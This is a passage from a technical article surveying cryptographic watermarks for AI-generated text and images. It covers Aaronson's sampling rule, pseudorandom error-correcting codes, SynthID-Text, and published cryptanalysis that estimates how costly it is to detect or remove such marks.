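The powers of t cancel, and integrating the constant p_i over t from 0 to 1 gives p_i. The sampler therefore picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. If a PRF supplies the u_i and no query repeats, no efficient observer can distinguish the output from ordinary sampling.

The detector recomputes u for each word in the text and adds up −ln(1 − u). It doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it doesn't need the prompt either. In text unrelated to the key, each term averages 1. In marked text, the chosen words tend to have large u, especially the unlikely ones. A chosen word that had probability 1/n contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average, which is 1 for a certain word, 1.5 for a word with probability 1/2 and 2.28 for a word with probability 1/5. If every choice were like the weather example, the average would be 1.78.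 A hundred such tokens would score about 178, compared with about 100 for unmarked text, whose score has a standard deviation of 10. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave OpenAI's prototype a reasonable signal.

### Twenty identical answers

The proof assumed fresh random numbers for every token, but the sampler computes them from the key and the last few tokens, so the same context always gives the same numbers. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely first words. With a fixed key, the sampler picks the same one every time. An observer who sends the prompt 20 times gets 20 identical first words, which an unmarked model would produce with probability 2 · (1/2)^20, or about 2 in a million. Each later word also has the same context as before, so the whole answer repeats.

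Leaving the first words unmarked does not help much, because the observer can tell the model to open every answer with the same sentence. Contexts also recur without an attacker, in stock phrases and refrains. Christ and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding only while no two outputs share a substring of a certain length, which no chatbot provider can promise.

### One token, one response, many queries

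The text schemes fall into three levels of security, according to how much an observer may see. At the first level, Aaronson's rule is secure for one token, or for longer text in which no context repeats. Schemes at the second level protect one whole response. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed the best known of these in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, and the main scheme in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* extends it. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, prove the same kind of guarantee for a method that also works on images. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, also has a version at this level. The third and strongest level is undetectability against many adaptive queries.

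| Scheme | Where the random numbers come from | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Key and the last few tokens | One token, or text with no repeated context |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A stored list, from a random starting point | One response no longer than the list |
| Yossef and colleagues | Key and a code for the output's meaning | One output, averaged over keys |
| Christ and colleagues | Key and a long, unpredictable stretch of the response | Any feasible number of adaptive queries |

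Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a scheme that does not use the context. Their key is a list of random numbers. The generator starts each response at a random place in the list and uses the numbers in order, returning to the beginning if it reaches the end. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the list, allowing for inserted and deleted words, so the mark can survive some editing.

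The scheme is weak because a prompt can have only as many different answers as the list has starting points. The automata paper tested it with a list of 256 entries. At that length, 20 long answers to one prompt have about a 53% chance of including two that are identical. An unmarked model would almost never repeat a long answer.

The automata scheme arranges the stored numbers in a ring and lets the sampler skip ahead at random. In one version it skips one or two places at each token, so the number of possible routes doubles with every token and identical long answers become rare. Detection takes about 8 seconds for a 256-token text, against 2,040 for the paper's own optimised version of the older detector. But the ring still has only 256 places, and at full precision each place fixes the choice of first token. If a prompt had a thousand equally likely one-token answers, the marked model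 could give at most 256 of them. A large number of possible texts does not prove that the scheme is undetectable, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* does not claim that it is.

The paper offers a second construction for the top rung. It hides a secret parity check in the random numbers and assumes that nobody can efficiently learn a sparse parity from noisy examples. The paper writes each token in binary. At the noise level of one third in its hardness assumption, the theorem's condition for finding the mark requires each binary digit to carry at least 0.95 bits of entropy on average, out of a possible 1. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 digits per token, so each token would have to carry about 16 bits of entropy. That is close to picking tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, which would not produce useful text.

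### Averaging over keys

Yossef and colleagues treat the generator as a black box. Their sampler draws N complete outputs from it, reduces each to a short code that represents its meaning, and computes a secret number for each code with a PRF. It then uses Aaronson's rule to choose a code, with each code's share of the N candidates as its probability, and returns a random candidate with that code. Averaged over keys, each candidate has a 1/N chance of being returned, so the output has exactly the generator's distribution.

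With one fixed key, the sampler is biased toward the same codes every time. The detector relies on this bias, and the theorem does not rule out that others notice it. Yossef and colleagues acknowledge this and measured the effect of a fixed key in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The FID between marked and unmarked images was 4.75 to 5.22, depending on the settings, compared with 4.64 between two unmarked sets. The variety of images from one prompt fell by about 1%, compared with 9% for Gaussian Shading. These changes are small, but they were measured on particular prompts and don't bound what a determined observer could find.

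A simpler scheme by Christ and colleagues also selects among complete outputs, redrawing a response until a PRF applied to the entire text returns b zeros. If the sampler marks only responses with enough entropy, the PRF almost never receives the same text twice, so the scheme is undetectable. The codes of Yossef and colleagues repeat often, which is an obstacle to a stronger theorem. They have only 4 to 12 bits, which allows at most 4,096 codes, and they have to be coarse so that an edited image keeps its code.

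Because both methods treat the generator as a black box, they need more candidates per response to lower the false-alarm rate. With b = 10, the simpler scheme needs about 1,024 drafts per response and flags one unmarked text in 1,024. Yossef and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable for a single output. The chance that at least one of N candidates would trigger the detector is at most N times its false-alarm rate, and the sampler can return only one of those candidates, so the detection rate has the same limit. With 32 candidates and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the detector could catch at most 32 marked images in a million. Yossef and colleagues therefore recommend testing images from one source in batches.

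### A nonce made of text

Christ and colleagues achieved the strongest guarantee by controlling the choice of each token, as Aaronson did, but using the opening of the response as the nonce. This works if the opening is unpredictable enough to serve as a random string. A counter would force the detector to try every value, as in Gaussian Shading, and a separate random string would have to appear in the text, where anyone could see it.

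Unpredictability is measured by empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the text it produced. A token with probability 1 adds 0 bits, one with probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 3.3 bits. In an example from a talk by Christ and colleagues, six tokens with probability 1 and seven with probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 add up to about 10 bits. The sampler can keep a running total because it has each token's probability during generation.

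The construction spells tokens in bits and works as follows:

1. Start with a tally of zero. Draw each bit with true randomness from the model's distribution and add its empirical entropy to the tally.
2. When the tally reaches λ, stop and call everything written so far the seed, r.
3. From then on, compute u = F(k, r, i) for the bit at position i, and write 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1.
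4. To detect the mark, try every opening stretch of the text as a possible seed. For each one, recompute the u values and score the rest, adding ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0.
5. If n bits follow the trial seed, report a watermark when the score exceeds n + λ√n.

In unrelated text, each bit scores 1 on average. In marked text, the average rises by ln 2 times the bit's entropy, to 1.61 when the model assigns probability 0.7 to a 1 and to 1.06 when it assigns 0.99. Marked text tested with the wrong seed scores like unrelated text, so the detector has to find the right seed.

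If someone copies only the middle of an essay, the seed is missing. A second version of the scheme therefore splits the text into blocks, each serving as the seed for the next. The detector must try different positions for the start of a seed, the end of that seed and the end of the marked block after it. For a 1,000-token essay encoded as 17,000 bits, there are about 800 billion combinations. Letting blocks end only at whole tokens would cut the number to about 170 million.

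### The hybrid argument

The proof starts from the marked model and reaches the ordinary one in two steps.

The first step replaces the PRF with a table of truly random entries, as in Rosulek's proof for encryption. The same reduction applies because the sampler uses the key only to evaluate the PRF.

The second step replaces the table with fresh random numbers for every bit. The position i never repeats within a response, so an observer can tell the difference only if two responses have the same seed. The proof has to bound the probability of a repeated seed when the observer picks each prompt after reading all the earlier responses.

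For any new prompt, an earlier seed s can become the seed again only if the model writes s and the tally first reaches λ at the end of s. The tally at that point is −log₂ of the probability of writing s given that prompt. If it has reached λ, that probability was at most 2^(−λ). If it hasn't, the sampler continues and the seed will be longer than s. Either way, the chance of reusing s is at most 2^(−λ), so with t − 1 earlier responses, the chance of reusing any of their seeds is at most (t − 1) · 2^(−λ).

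This also defends against the obvious attack of pasting an old response into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. The repeated words are predictable, so they add almost nothing to the tally, and the sampler does not start marking until the model produces new material. Aaronson's rule lacks this safeguard because it depends only on the last few words, not on how surprising they were.

Once every u is fresh and uniform, the sampler outputs each 1 with exactly the model's probability, so the chain ends at the ordinary model. Over q responses, the observer's advantage is at most the advantage against the PRF plus about q²/2^(λ+1). With λ = 128 and a trillion responses, the second term is around one in 680 trillion.

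Seed length matters in practice because short seeds can repeat. In their talk, Christ and colleagues illustrated the method with a 40-bit seed in an essay on music and mathematics. An observer who repeatedly asked for a run of coin flips followed by an essay would have a 50% chance of seeing a 40-bit seed repeat within about 1.2 million responses. The two responses with the same seed would then contain the same essay.

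### How much text the detector needs

The proof of undetectability holds for any text. The proof that the detector finds the mark applies only if a response of L bits has an empirical entropy of at least about 5.8 · λ · √L. With λ = 128 and 2 bits of entropy per token, a response would have to be 2.3 million tokens long to meet this condition.

The number is so large because λ sets both the seed length and the detection threshold. 128 bits is a sensible seed length, but the same value as a threshold requires a score 128 standard deviations above average. A provider could set the two separately. With a 128-bit seed, a threshold of 8 standard deviations and a rule to ignore trial seeds that leave only a short remainder, about 950 tokens would usually be enough, with a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a billion. Using Aaronson's rule on whole tokens after the seed would reduce the number of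 tokens further, since the score would then contain one noisy term per token instead of 17. The hybrid argument would still hold, because it requires only that the sampler produce the right probabilities from uniform numbers.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) says that the construction lacked experimental validation and that evaluations pointed to slow generation. The paper proposes a hybrid that uses Aaronson's rule but turns the watermark off whenever the last few tokens had too little entropy. This weakens the paper's own detection tests, which rely on predictable contexts, but the construction's proof does not apply to the hybrid because contexts will keep repeating. At 2 bits of entropy per token, four tokens hold only 8 bits, whereas a 128-bit seed takes 64 tokens.

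### Why predictable text stays unmarked

Christ and colleagues prove that no sound scheme can mark short or predictable answers and remain undetectable.

Suppose a scheme regularly marks answers with at most t bits of empirical entropy. Each such answer has a probability of at least 2^(−t), so there are at most 2^t of them. The detector often flags these answers when they come from the marked model, but soundness means that it rarely flags the ordinary model's answers. The two models must therefore give some of these answers with different frequencies. An observer without the key can detect the difference by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers, which takes a number of queries that grows like 2^t. The 20 identical answers are the case t = 1. At 10 bits there are at most 1,024 answers to count, which is still easy, but at 128 bits counting is infeasible.

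Whether a response can carry a watermark depends on the entropy of that particular response, and a model's average entropy can be misleading. Christ and colleagues give the example of a model that usually ends its answer at once but occasionally writes a very long random string. If it writes 100,000 random bits one time in a hundred, its average entropy is above 1,000 bits, yet 99 answers in 100 are empty and cannot carry a mark. A model's list of the first hundred prime numbers cannot carry one either, however varied its answers on other subjects are.

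### Robust marks in low-entropy text

The limit applies to the entropy of the whole response, so a long text can qualify even if each token adds little. The construction of Christ and colleagues uses this, but it works only if large blocks of text stay unchanged, because one altered word in the seed changes every later value of u. Later schemes based on pseudorandom codes tolerate more editing but need far more entropy. In general, a constant fraction of tokens must each carry about as many bits of entropy as it takes to specify a word in the vocabulary.

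*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) lowered this requirement to a single bit. Its first theorem assumes that learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of solving binary equations when some of the answers are wrong, takes close to exponential time. Under that assumption, the theorem gives an undetectable watermark that survives random replacement of almost half the tokens, provided that a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage carry one bit of entropy each. The vocabulary can be arbitrarily large. In the paper's model of editing, an adversary decides in advance how to replace each word, for instance with a synonym or a black bar, and the positions that change are then chosen at random.

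A real editor also chooses which positions to change, and the results for this case are weaker. For random deletions, Mazor and colleagues need either a kind of code that nobody has yet built or the assumption that the prompt is "natural", meaning that the errors made in embedding the code look like independent random noise. They concede that this assumption is unrealistic, because words in ordinary language depend on one another and their entropy is uneven.

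The published version also covers an adversary who inserts, deletes and replaces tokens at will. This result relies on a newer and less standard conjecture about "permuted codes", and it requires the one-bit tokens to make up a constant fraction δ of the output. The share of tokens the adversary may edit then grows only like δ⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that share is about 6% if half the tokens carry a bit, and 0.01% if a tenth do.

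Mazor and colleagues also give an upper limit, far above these figures. When each token carries only one bit, no sound scheme can survive every possible change to half of the tokens. Suppose a model writes a long sequence of "Zero" and "One" with equal probability. By changing up to half the words, an adversary can turn any output into any one of about half the possible sequences. Either some of those changes remove the watermark, or the detector flags at least about half of all random sequences and is no longer sound.

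## Pseudorandom codes and what it costs to break them

The detector for Gaussian Shading has to try every nonce the provider has used, and the 2023 text scheme of Christ and colleagues needs an unedited stretch of text to serve as a nonce. A pseudorandom code removes both requirements. It is an error-correcting code whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. The provider draws a fresh codeword for every output and uses it in place of the generator's random bits. All codewords share one hidden structure, so the detector can check for all of them with a single test. Error correction lets that test succeed even when some of the bits are wrong.

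Christ and Gunn point out that a stored list of random seeds cannot match this. If the list is short enough for the provider to search in full, an attacker can request enough outputs to see seeds repeat.

A PRF alone gives a fragile version of such a code. The provider draws ℓ random bits and computes each later bit by applying the PRF to the ℓ bits before it. The detector tests whether each later bit follows this rule and counts how many do. Each test needs ℓ + 1 correct bits. With ℓ = 128 and 1% of the bits wrong, 27% of the tests have all the correct bits they need, but with 5% wrong, only one in 750 does. A smaller ℓ tolerates more errors, but the opening bits then repeat sooner, as short seeds do. Christ and Gunn find this tradeoff in the earlier hash-based text watermarks, and they avoid it with tests that each involve only a few scattered, secret positions.

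### A secret set of sparse checks

The construction uses a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. A parity check is a set of positions whose bits must add up to an even number. Addition here is modulo 2, so adding two strings means XORing them.

1. The provider chooses a secret matrix P with r rows and n columns. Each row is one parity check, with t ones in random places and zeros elsewhere.
2. It chooses a matrix G with n rows and g columns, at random except that PG = 0. Any sum of columns of G therefore passes every check.
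3. It chooses a random n-bit string z, called the pad.
4. For each output, it draws a fresh random string s of g bits and a noise string e with few ones. The codeword is x = Gs + e + z.
5. To test a string x, the detector adds z and counts the checks that fail. It reports a watermark if fewer than (1/2 − r^(−1/4)) · r of them do.

The test works because P(x + z) = PGs + Pe = Pe. The noise is sparse and each check covers few positions, so most checks pass. A string unrelated to the key fails about half of them. Without the pad, the all-zero string would pass every check under every key, so the code would not be sound.

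Suppose a toy code has eight positions and four checks, on positions {1, 2, 5}, {2, 3, 6}, {3, 4, 7} and {1, 4, 8}. G has two columns, and the provider draws s = 11, so Gs is the sum of both columns.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First column of G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second column of G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
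| Noise e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Codeword x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detector adds z to x and gets 11010010. Only the check on positions 2, 3 and 6 fails, because the noise flipped position 6. A random string would fail two of the four checks on average. Four checks are very little evidence, but a real code has thousands.

In an image generator, the codeword sets the signs of the latent, as the ciphertext does in Gaussian Shading. In a text generator, it influences each binary choice. If the model gives probability 0.7 to a 1, the sampler always writes 1 when the codeword bit is 1, and writes 1 with probability 0.4 when the codeword bit is 0. The overall probability of a 1 is still 0.7, and the text differs from the codeword 20% of the time. When the model gives probability 0.99 to a 1, the text differs 49% of the time and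 carries almost no trace of that codeword bit.

### What the assumptions hide

Hiding the codewords relies on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, which is that nobody can efficiently tell Gs + e from random bits, even knowing G. Without the noise e, anyone with G could use linear algebra to test whether a string is a sum of G's columns.

LPN, however, applies to a completely random G, and this G has sparse checks built into it. The proof therefore also relies on the planted XOR assumption, under which no efficient test can tell a random linear space from one that secretly satisfies a sparse parity check. The proof first uses planted XOR to replace G with a random matrix, then uses LPN to replace the codewords with random bits. Because G satisfies r secret checks and the assumption covers only one, Christ and Gunn add the checks one at a time in a hybrid argument, which multiplies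 the bound on the attacker's advantage for that step by r.

Planted XOR is a much less established assumption than LPN. Christ and Gunn first assumed it with a number of samples proportional to n, but an anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem made it false for that many samples. They repaired the proof by using fewer samples. They also give a version that avoids planted XOR by making G so narrow that it is statistically close to random, even for an observer with unlimited computing power. But s then has only about log² n bits, so LPN has to resist attackers with far more than polynomial time.

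The 2023 text scheme needed only a PRF, which does not appear to be enough for a pseudorandom code. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) cites two results that rule out any construction that uses random oracles, public-key encryption or even an idealised form of program obfuscation as a black box. An undetectable watermark that survives errors faces the same limitation even if it is not built from a pseudorandom code. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* explains that if a language model with such a watermark is asked for a random sequence of "apple" and "orange", its answers are themselves codewords of a pseudorandom code. A provider that wants to tolerate a constant rate of errors therefore has to trust a more specialised assumption than the security of a cipher.

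### The image watermark

Gunn and colleagues built their image watermark from this code, with n = 16,384 and checks of t = 3 positions each. Their detector gives more weight to latent values far from zero, whose signs are less likely to flip during inversion. They prove that the false-alarm rate for any fixed image stays below a limit the provider chooses.

They compared the results with ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1 images:

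| Measure | No watermark | Pseudorandom code |
|---|---|---|
| FID, COCO captions | 76.40 | 76.60 |
| FID, Stable Diffusion prompts | 63.46 | 63.74 |
| CLIP score, COCO captions | 0.479 | 0.477 |
| CLIP score, Stable Diffusion prompts | 0.612 | 0.615 |
| LPIPS, one prompt at a time | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The FID differences are within the standard errors of about 0.3. The neural network that had learned to recognise Gaussian Shading learned every watermark in the comparison except this one. It memorised its 15,000 training images and scored 50% on new ones, the same as guessing. The watermark could also carry a 512-bit message, or about 2,500 bits if nobody altered the image.

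These tests are good evidence about quality but weak evidence about undetectability. A check on three positions can't be detected from any single position, so a network that learns by gradual improvement gets little signal to learn from. An attacker who knows how the code works can search for checks directly. Gunn and colleagues warn against using their parameters where undetectability is critical, because the parameters are small and do not meet the conditions of the proof. Their undetectability theorem, as printed in the 2024 preprint, mistakenly bounds the observer's advantage by one half plus a small term, which would allow correct guesses three times in four. Their argument supports a bound of the small term alone.

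### Edits and detector queries

Christ and Gunn's basic code handles flipped bits, which is enough for images because a latent always has the same length. But deleting a word from a text shifts everything after it. To handle random deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. A random block of 101 bits typically has a surplus of about eight zeros or ones, so losing a few bits usually leaves the majority unchanged. The detector cuts the shortened text into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. This gives a noisy version of the codeword, which the detector can recognise using the LDPC code.

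Deletions chosen by an editor are harder to withstand. According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, a 2024 scheme by Golowich and Moitra was the first to survive a constant rate of arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions. It assumes the existence of a weak PRF in which each output bit depends on only about log n input bits. Its alphabet grows with the length of the code, so every word needs high entropy, but realistic text has only about one bit per word.

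Attackers can also adapt to what they have seen. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* gives an example of a watermarked model that checks whether its prompt carries the mark and, if so, leaves its answer unmarked. This check doesn't make the watermark easier to remove with random edits, but an attacker can get a marked answer, send it back unedited as a prompt and receive unmarked text.

The paper proves that a slightly modified LDPC code avoids this problem. With suitable parameters, its detector tolerates any error rate below one half, even if the attacker has the encoding key and chooses which bits to flip. No code can do better, because flipping half the bits can make a codeword completely random. If the code must carry even a one-bit message, the limit is one quarter. Two random-looking codewords differ in about half their positions, so a string halfway between them is a quarter of the way from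 each, and no decoder can tell which message it came from. The robustness proof needs no hardness assumption, but the proof that codewords look random still assumes LPN is hard.

The paper defines an ideal pseudorandom code for settings where attackers can also query the detector. These attackers should be unable to distinguish the real encoder and decoder from an imaginary service that outputs truly random strings, stores them, and accepts only strings close to one of them. This single requirement covers pseudorandomness, soundness and adaptive robustness. A PRF can turn any adaptively robust one-bit code into an ideal one without reducing its error tolerance. If the encoding key is public, the upgraded code tolerates fewer errors, and the security proof treats a hash function as a random oracle.

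### Measured in operations

These theorems describe what happens as n grows. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many operations attacks need at sizes a provider could use. It reports the base-2 logarithm of that number, called bits of security. Cryptographers usually aim for 128 bits.

For the image scheme with t = 3, detecting the mark takes about 2^22 (four million) operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Larger values of t increase security, but even t = 7 gives less than 46 bits. The table lists these figures beside the strength of the detector's signal, which is roughly √r · (1 − 2ρ)^t standard deviations when a fraction ρ of the signs is wrong. Wang and colleagues measured ρ = 7.4% on unedited images with t = 3.

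| Positions per check, t | Possible checks | Cost of detection with G | Signal, 7.4% errors | Signal, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2^39 | 2^22 | 78 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2^51 | 2^28 | 66 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2^63 | 2^34 | 56 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2^75 | 2^40 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2^86 | 2^45 | 41 | 0.2 |

The provider can use t = 7 on clean images, but only t = 3 gives a clear result on badly damaged ones, where each extra position per check removes more than half the remaining signal.

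A second way to detect the mark exploits a fault in key generation. The published procedure builds most rows of G by adding t − 1 earlier rows, and sometimes two rows are identical. The two corresponding positions then agree in every codeword, apart from noise. The toy code has this fault, since positions 1, 4 and 6 always carry the same bit before noise and padding. At t = 3, practically every image key is weak in this way, with about 15 duplicated rows on average. At t = 7, only about one key in seven billion is weak. Wang and colleagues count the computation needed to examine many keys until they find a weak one, so their figures for large t are of little use for judging the risk to a provider with a single key.

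They tested both methods on Stable Diffusion with 128 keys and 16 images per key. At t = 3, the true-positive rates were 93% and 96%, with no false alarms, on the watermark that the neural network could not learn. The attacker did not need the provider's own model, since the rates were 61% and 95% when Stable Diffusion 1.5 did the inversion instead of 2.1. At t = 4, weak keys occurred only 2.3% of the time, and the other method's true-positive rate fell to 66%, with 4% false alarms.

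For text, Wang and colleagues struggled to produce a usable watermark to attack. They implemented Christ and Gunn's scheme on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writing 1,024 tokens at a time. Even the legitimate detector could not find the mark at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, or at 1.2. At 1.4 it found the mark in 60% of the texts, but the model had begun to mix languages. They ran their attacks at 1.8 and succeeded, but the text at that temperature was almost unreadable, so no provider would deploy the watermark in that form.

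### Removal and the 75-bit limit

The removal attack recovers the noise e from a codeword, so the attacker learns which bits are already wrong. Suppose 15% are wrong and the attacker can flip another 20%. Random flips would undo some of the old errors and leave 29% of the bits wrong, but an attacker who knows e can avoid them and reach 35%. For text codes of up to 2^17 bits, recovering the noise takes at most 2^75 operations, whatever the value of t. At 2^24 bits it takes about 2^122 operations, so 128-bit security would need an even longer code. At 17 bits per token, 2^24 bits is about a million tokens, while the longest output Wang and colleagues considered was 32,768 tokens.

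Wang and colleagues write that this attack also breaks adaptive robustness. That need not contradict the theorem in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, which already allows the attacker to place errors in the worst possible positions. In the example, a code that tolerates 35% errors would survive, but one designed only for random damage might not. The 75-bit figure therefore measures the work needed to make edits more efficient, and a provider can also respond by leaving a wider margin for errors.

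On 100 marked images at t = 3, the attack removed the mark from 67% with pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255, and from 96% with changes of at most 16. Recovering the noise probably contributed little to this success. The encoder flips fewer than 2% of the signs, so an attacker who instead pushed against the signs read from the image would have nearly the same target.

### Keeping the encoding key secret

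All these attacks start from G and z. Wang and colleagues assume that the provider publishes both, so that anyone can add a mark but only a regulator with P can detect it. Gunn and colleagues instead keep G and P together in one secret key, so an attacker on their system has only the images.

At t = 3, secrecy makes little difference. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that an attacker can test every possible check, roughly n³ of them, for correlation with the marked images. Here there are about 730 billion candidates. At the measured error rate, a true check gives the same answer on 81% of images and a false one on about 50%, so around 150 images would be enough to identify the true checks. An ordinary computer could finish the search in hours, giving the attacker the detection key.

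Weak keys make the code even easier to break. A pair of positions that always agree is a parity check with t = 2, a setting Gunn and colleagues had rejected because fast attacks exist against it. Their key generator produces such checks by accident at t = 3. An attacker would have only 134 million pairs of positions to try, and would need fewer than a hundred images to find the pairs that always agree.

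At t = 7, keeping G secret adds much more security. Without G, the plain search has 2^86 candidates, while an attacker who has G needs 2^45 operations. Cleverer searches may narrow that gap, but a provider that doesn't need public encoding has good reason to keep G secret.

### Why the proof and the attacks can both be right

The undetectability theorem covers attackers whose running time is polynomial in n, and it requires t to grow in proportion to log n. The number of possible checks then grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial. This rules out every polynomial-time search in the limit, but it gives no guarantee at n = 16,384 (2^14), the size of the image latents. If t is half of log₂ n, there are 2^178 possible checks at n = 2^20 but only 2^86 at n = 2^14.

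The tested image scheme also does not meet the theorem's conditions. It keeps t at 3 because its message decoder fails at useful error rates if t grows. Its noise is also far too low for LPN to be hard. Gunn and colleagues set the noise rate so that, if s has λ random bits, any λ positions of the codeword are free of noise half the time. Someone who knows G and the message can therefore pick λ positions, solve for s as if there were no noise, and expect to succeed after a few attempts.

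The attacks leave the pictures' quality scores unchanged, so a provider that cares only about quality could accept the pictures as they are. But the provider no longer has the assurance that no efficient test can distinguish watermarked pictures from unwatermarked ones, and outsiders now have a detector they can use to check whether an attempt to remove the watermark has worked.

### Repairs

Wang and colleagues propose three changes:

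- **Larger parameters.** To make recovering the checks from G cost about 2^128 operations, the code needs around 2^20 bits at t = 15, or 2^32 bits at t = 9. The largest latent they considered has 2^16 values, so image generators cannot reach either.
- **A new key generator.** It draws the checks in P first and then computes G from them, which takes about n³ steps instead of n² but only once per key.
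- **More noise and a different way to carry messages.** Christ and Gunn's design uses the pseudorandom code only for a random seed and encrypts the message separately, as Gaussian Shading++ does. This allows t to grow.

The new key generator is meant to make weak keys negligibly rare, but it cannot do so at t = 3. Among 16,000 random checks on three positions each, about nine pairs share two positions. Adding the two checks in such a pair produces a check on just two positions, which is the fault the new generator was supposed to remove. The generator therefore needs a larger t. Wang and colleagues also suggest that image watermarks might do better to aim for robustness and give up on undetectability.

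### Codes without sparse checks

All the constructions before December 2025 hide a structure that involves only about log n positions, because errors would destroy a larger one. An attacker can therefore always search for it in n^(log n) time. Christ, Golowich and colleagues replaced this structure with permuted codes. This change also gives robustness to arbitrary edits and to attackers who know the detection key.

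The paper's main example starts from a Reed–Solomon code. The message is a polynomial with k coefficients, and the codeword lists its values at n points. The secret key shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols at each position, and random noise then replaces some of the symbols. The permuted codes conjecture is that the results look random. The paper lists attacks that work if any of these three steps is missing. As evidence for the conjecture, it shows that the conjecture follows from an earlier one about "permuted puzzles", and that over small alphabets a number of codewords proportional to log n is statistically random. But both conjectures are recent, and the watermark tolerates few edits. With α bits of entropy per token, it survives edits to a share of the text that grows like α⁷. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that share is under 1% at half a bit per token.

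*Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, November 2026) gives a first estimate of the concrete cost. Its test needs no key and counts the positions at which two responses have the same symbol. The key shuffles and relabels both responses in the same way, so it does not change the count. Two different polynomials with k coefficients can agree at no more than k − 1 points, so high counts are slightly rarer in marked text than in random strings. Noise hides most of this effect, but the effect adds up over many pairs.

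An attacker needs about 6/√D responses, where D measures the evidence in one pair and is roughly ρ^(4k)/(2 · k!) if each symbol survives with probability ρ. With ρ = 0.8, that is about 80 responses at k = 3 and 100 trillion at k = 20. The number grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the code, which is consistent with the conjecture.

A longer response allows a larger k. For 300-word responses from GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, Liu and Sakzad estimate that the attacker needs between 2^29 (more than 500 million) and 2^58 responses under one key, and has to compare every pair. Raising the number of responses needed to 2^128 takes responses of about 1,000 to 1,600 words from GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 words from Llama-2-7B. In experiments with a code of 17 symbols, 1,000 GPT-2 responses were enough to separate marked from unmarked text perfectly, and the measured attack effort mostly matched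 the theory.

These figures assume that the watermark skips binary choices whose outcome is nearly certain. Without that rule, 65% of Llama's binary choices and 36% of GPT-2's would disagree with the codeword at least 49% of the time. If the remaining choices still disagree more than about 29% of the time on average, the standard efficient decoder cannot recover any useful code. The attacker also has to know which choices carry bits. By these estimates, permuted codes are far harder to distinguish than the LDPC codes at t = 3, but the estimates cover only one attack, and a better attack would lower the estimated difficulty.

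## Text watermarks in commercial use

Deployed text watermarks have weaker guarantees than the constructions of Christ and colleagues. Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. *ByteMark* (2026), a proposal for a watermark that many providers could share, cites these two systems as existing deployments. The proof behind SynthID-Text covers only one response at a time, and an outsider allowed to send many prompts can detect the watermark without the key.

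### The tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published the scheme in *Nature*. It chooses each token in a knockout tournament:

1. A hash function turns the secret key and the last four tokens into a seed.
2. From the seed, the sampler computes 30 pseudorandom bits for every token in the vocabulary, one for each layer of the tournament.
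3. It draws 2^30 candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats, and pairs them at random.
4. In each pair, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0. A coin flip settles ties.
5. The sampler pairs the winners again and compares their second bits, and continues until one token remains.

Drawing a billion candidates for every word would be far too slow, but the sampler can calculate the winner's distribution directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula. If a token has probability p before a layer and its bit is g, its probability afterwards is

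p · (1 + g − r),

where r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Three layers applied to the earlier weather example might go as follows:

| Next word | Model's probability | Bits | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| wet | 0.30 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

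These bits favour "wet", but other bits would have favoured another word. Since every bit is a fair coin flip, g and r both average ½, so the factor 1 + g − r averages 1. Each layer has its own independent bits, so the same holds at every layer, and each word keeps the probability the model gave it when averaged over seeds. A word with probability 0 or 1 keeps that probability under every seed.

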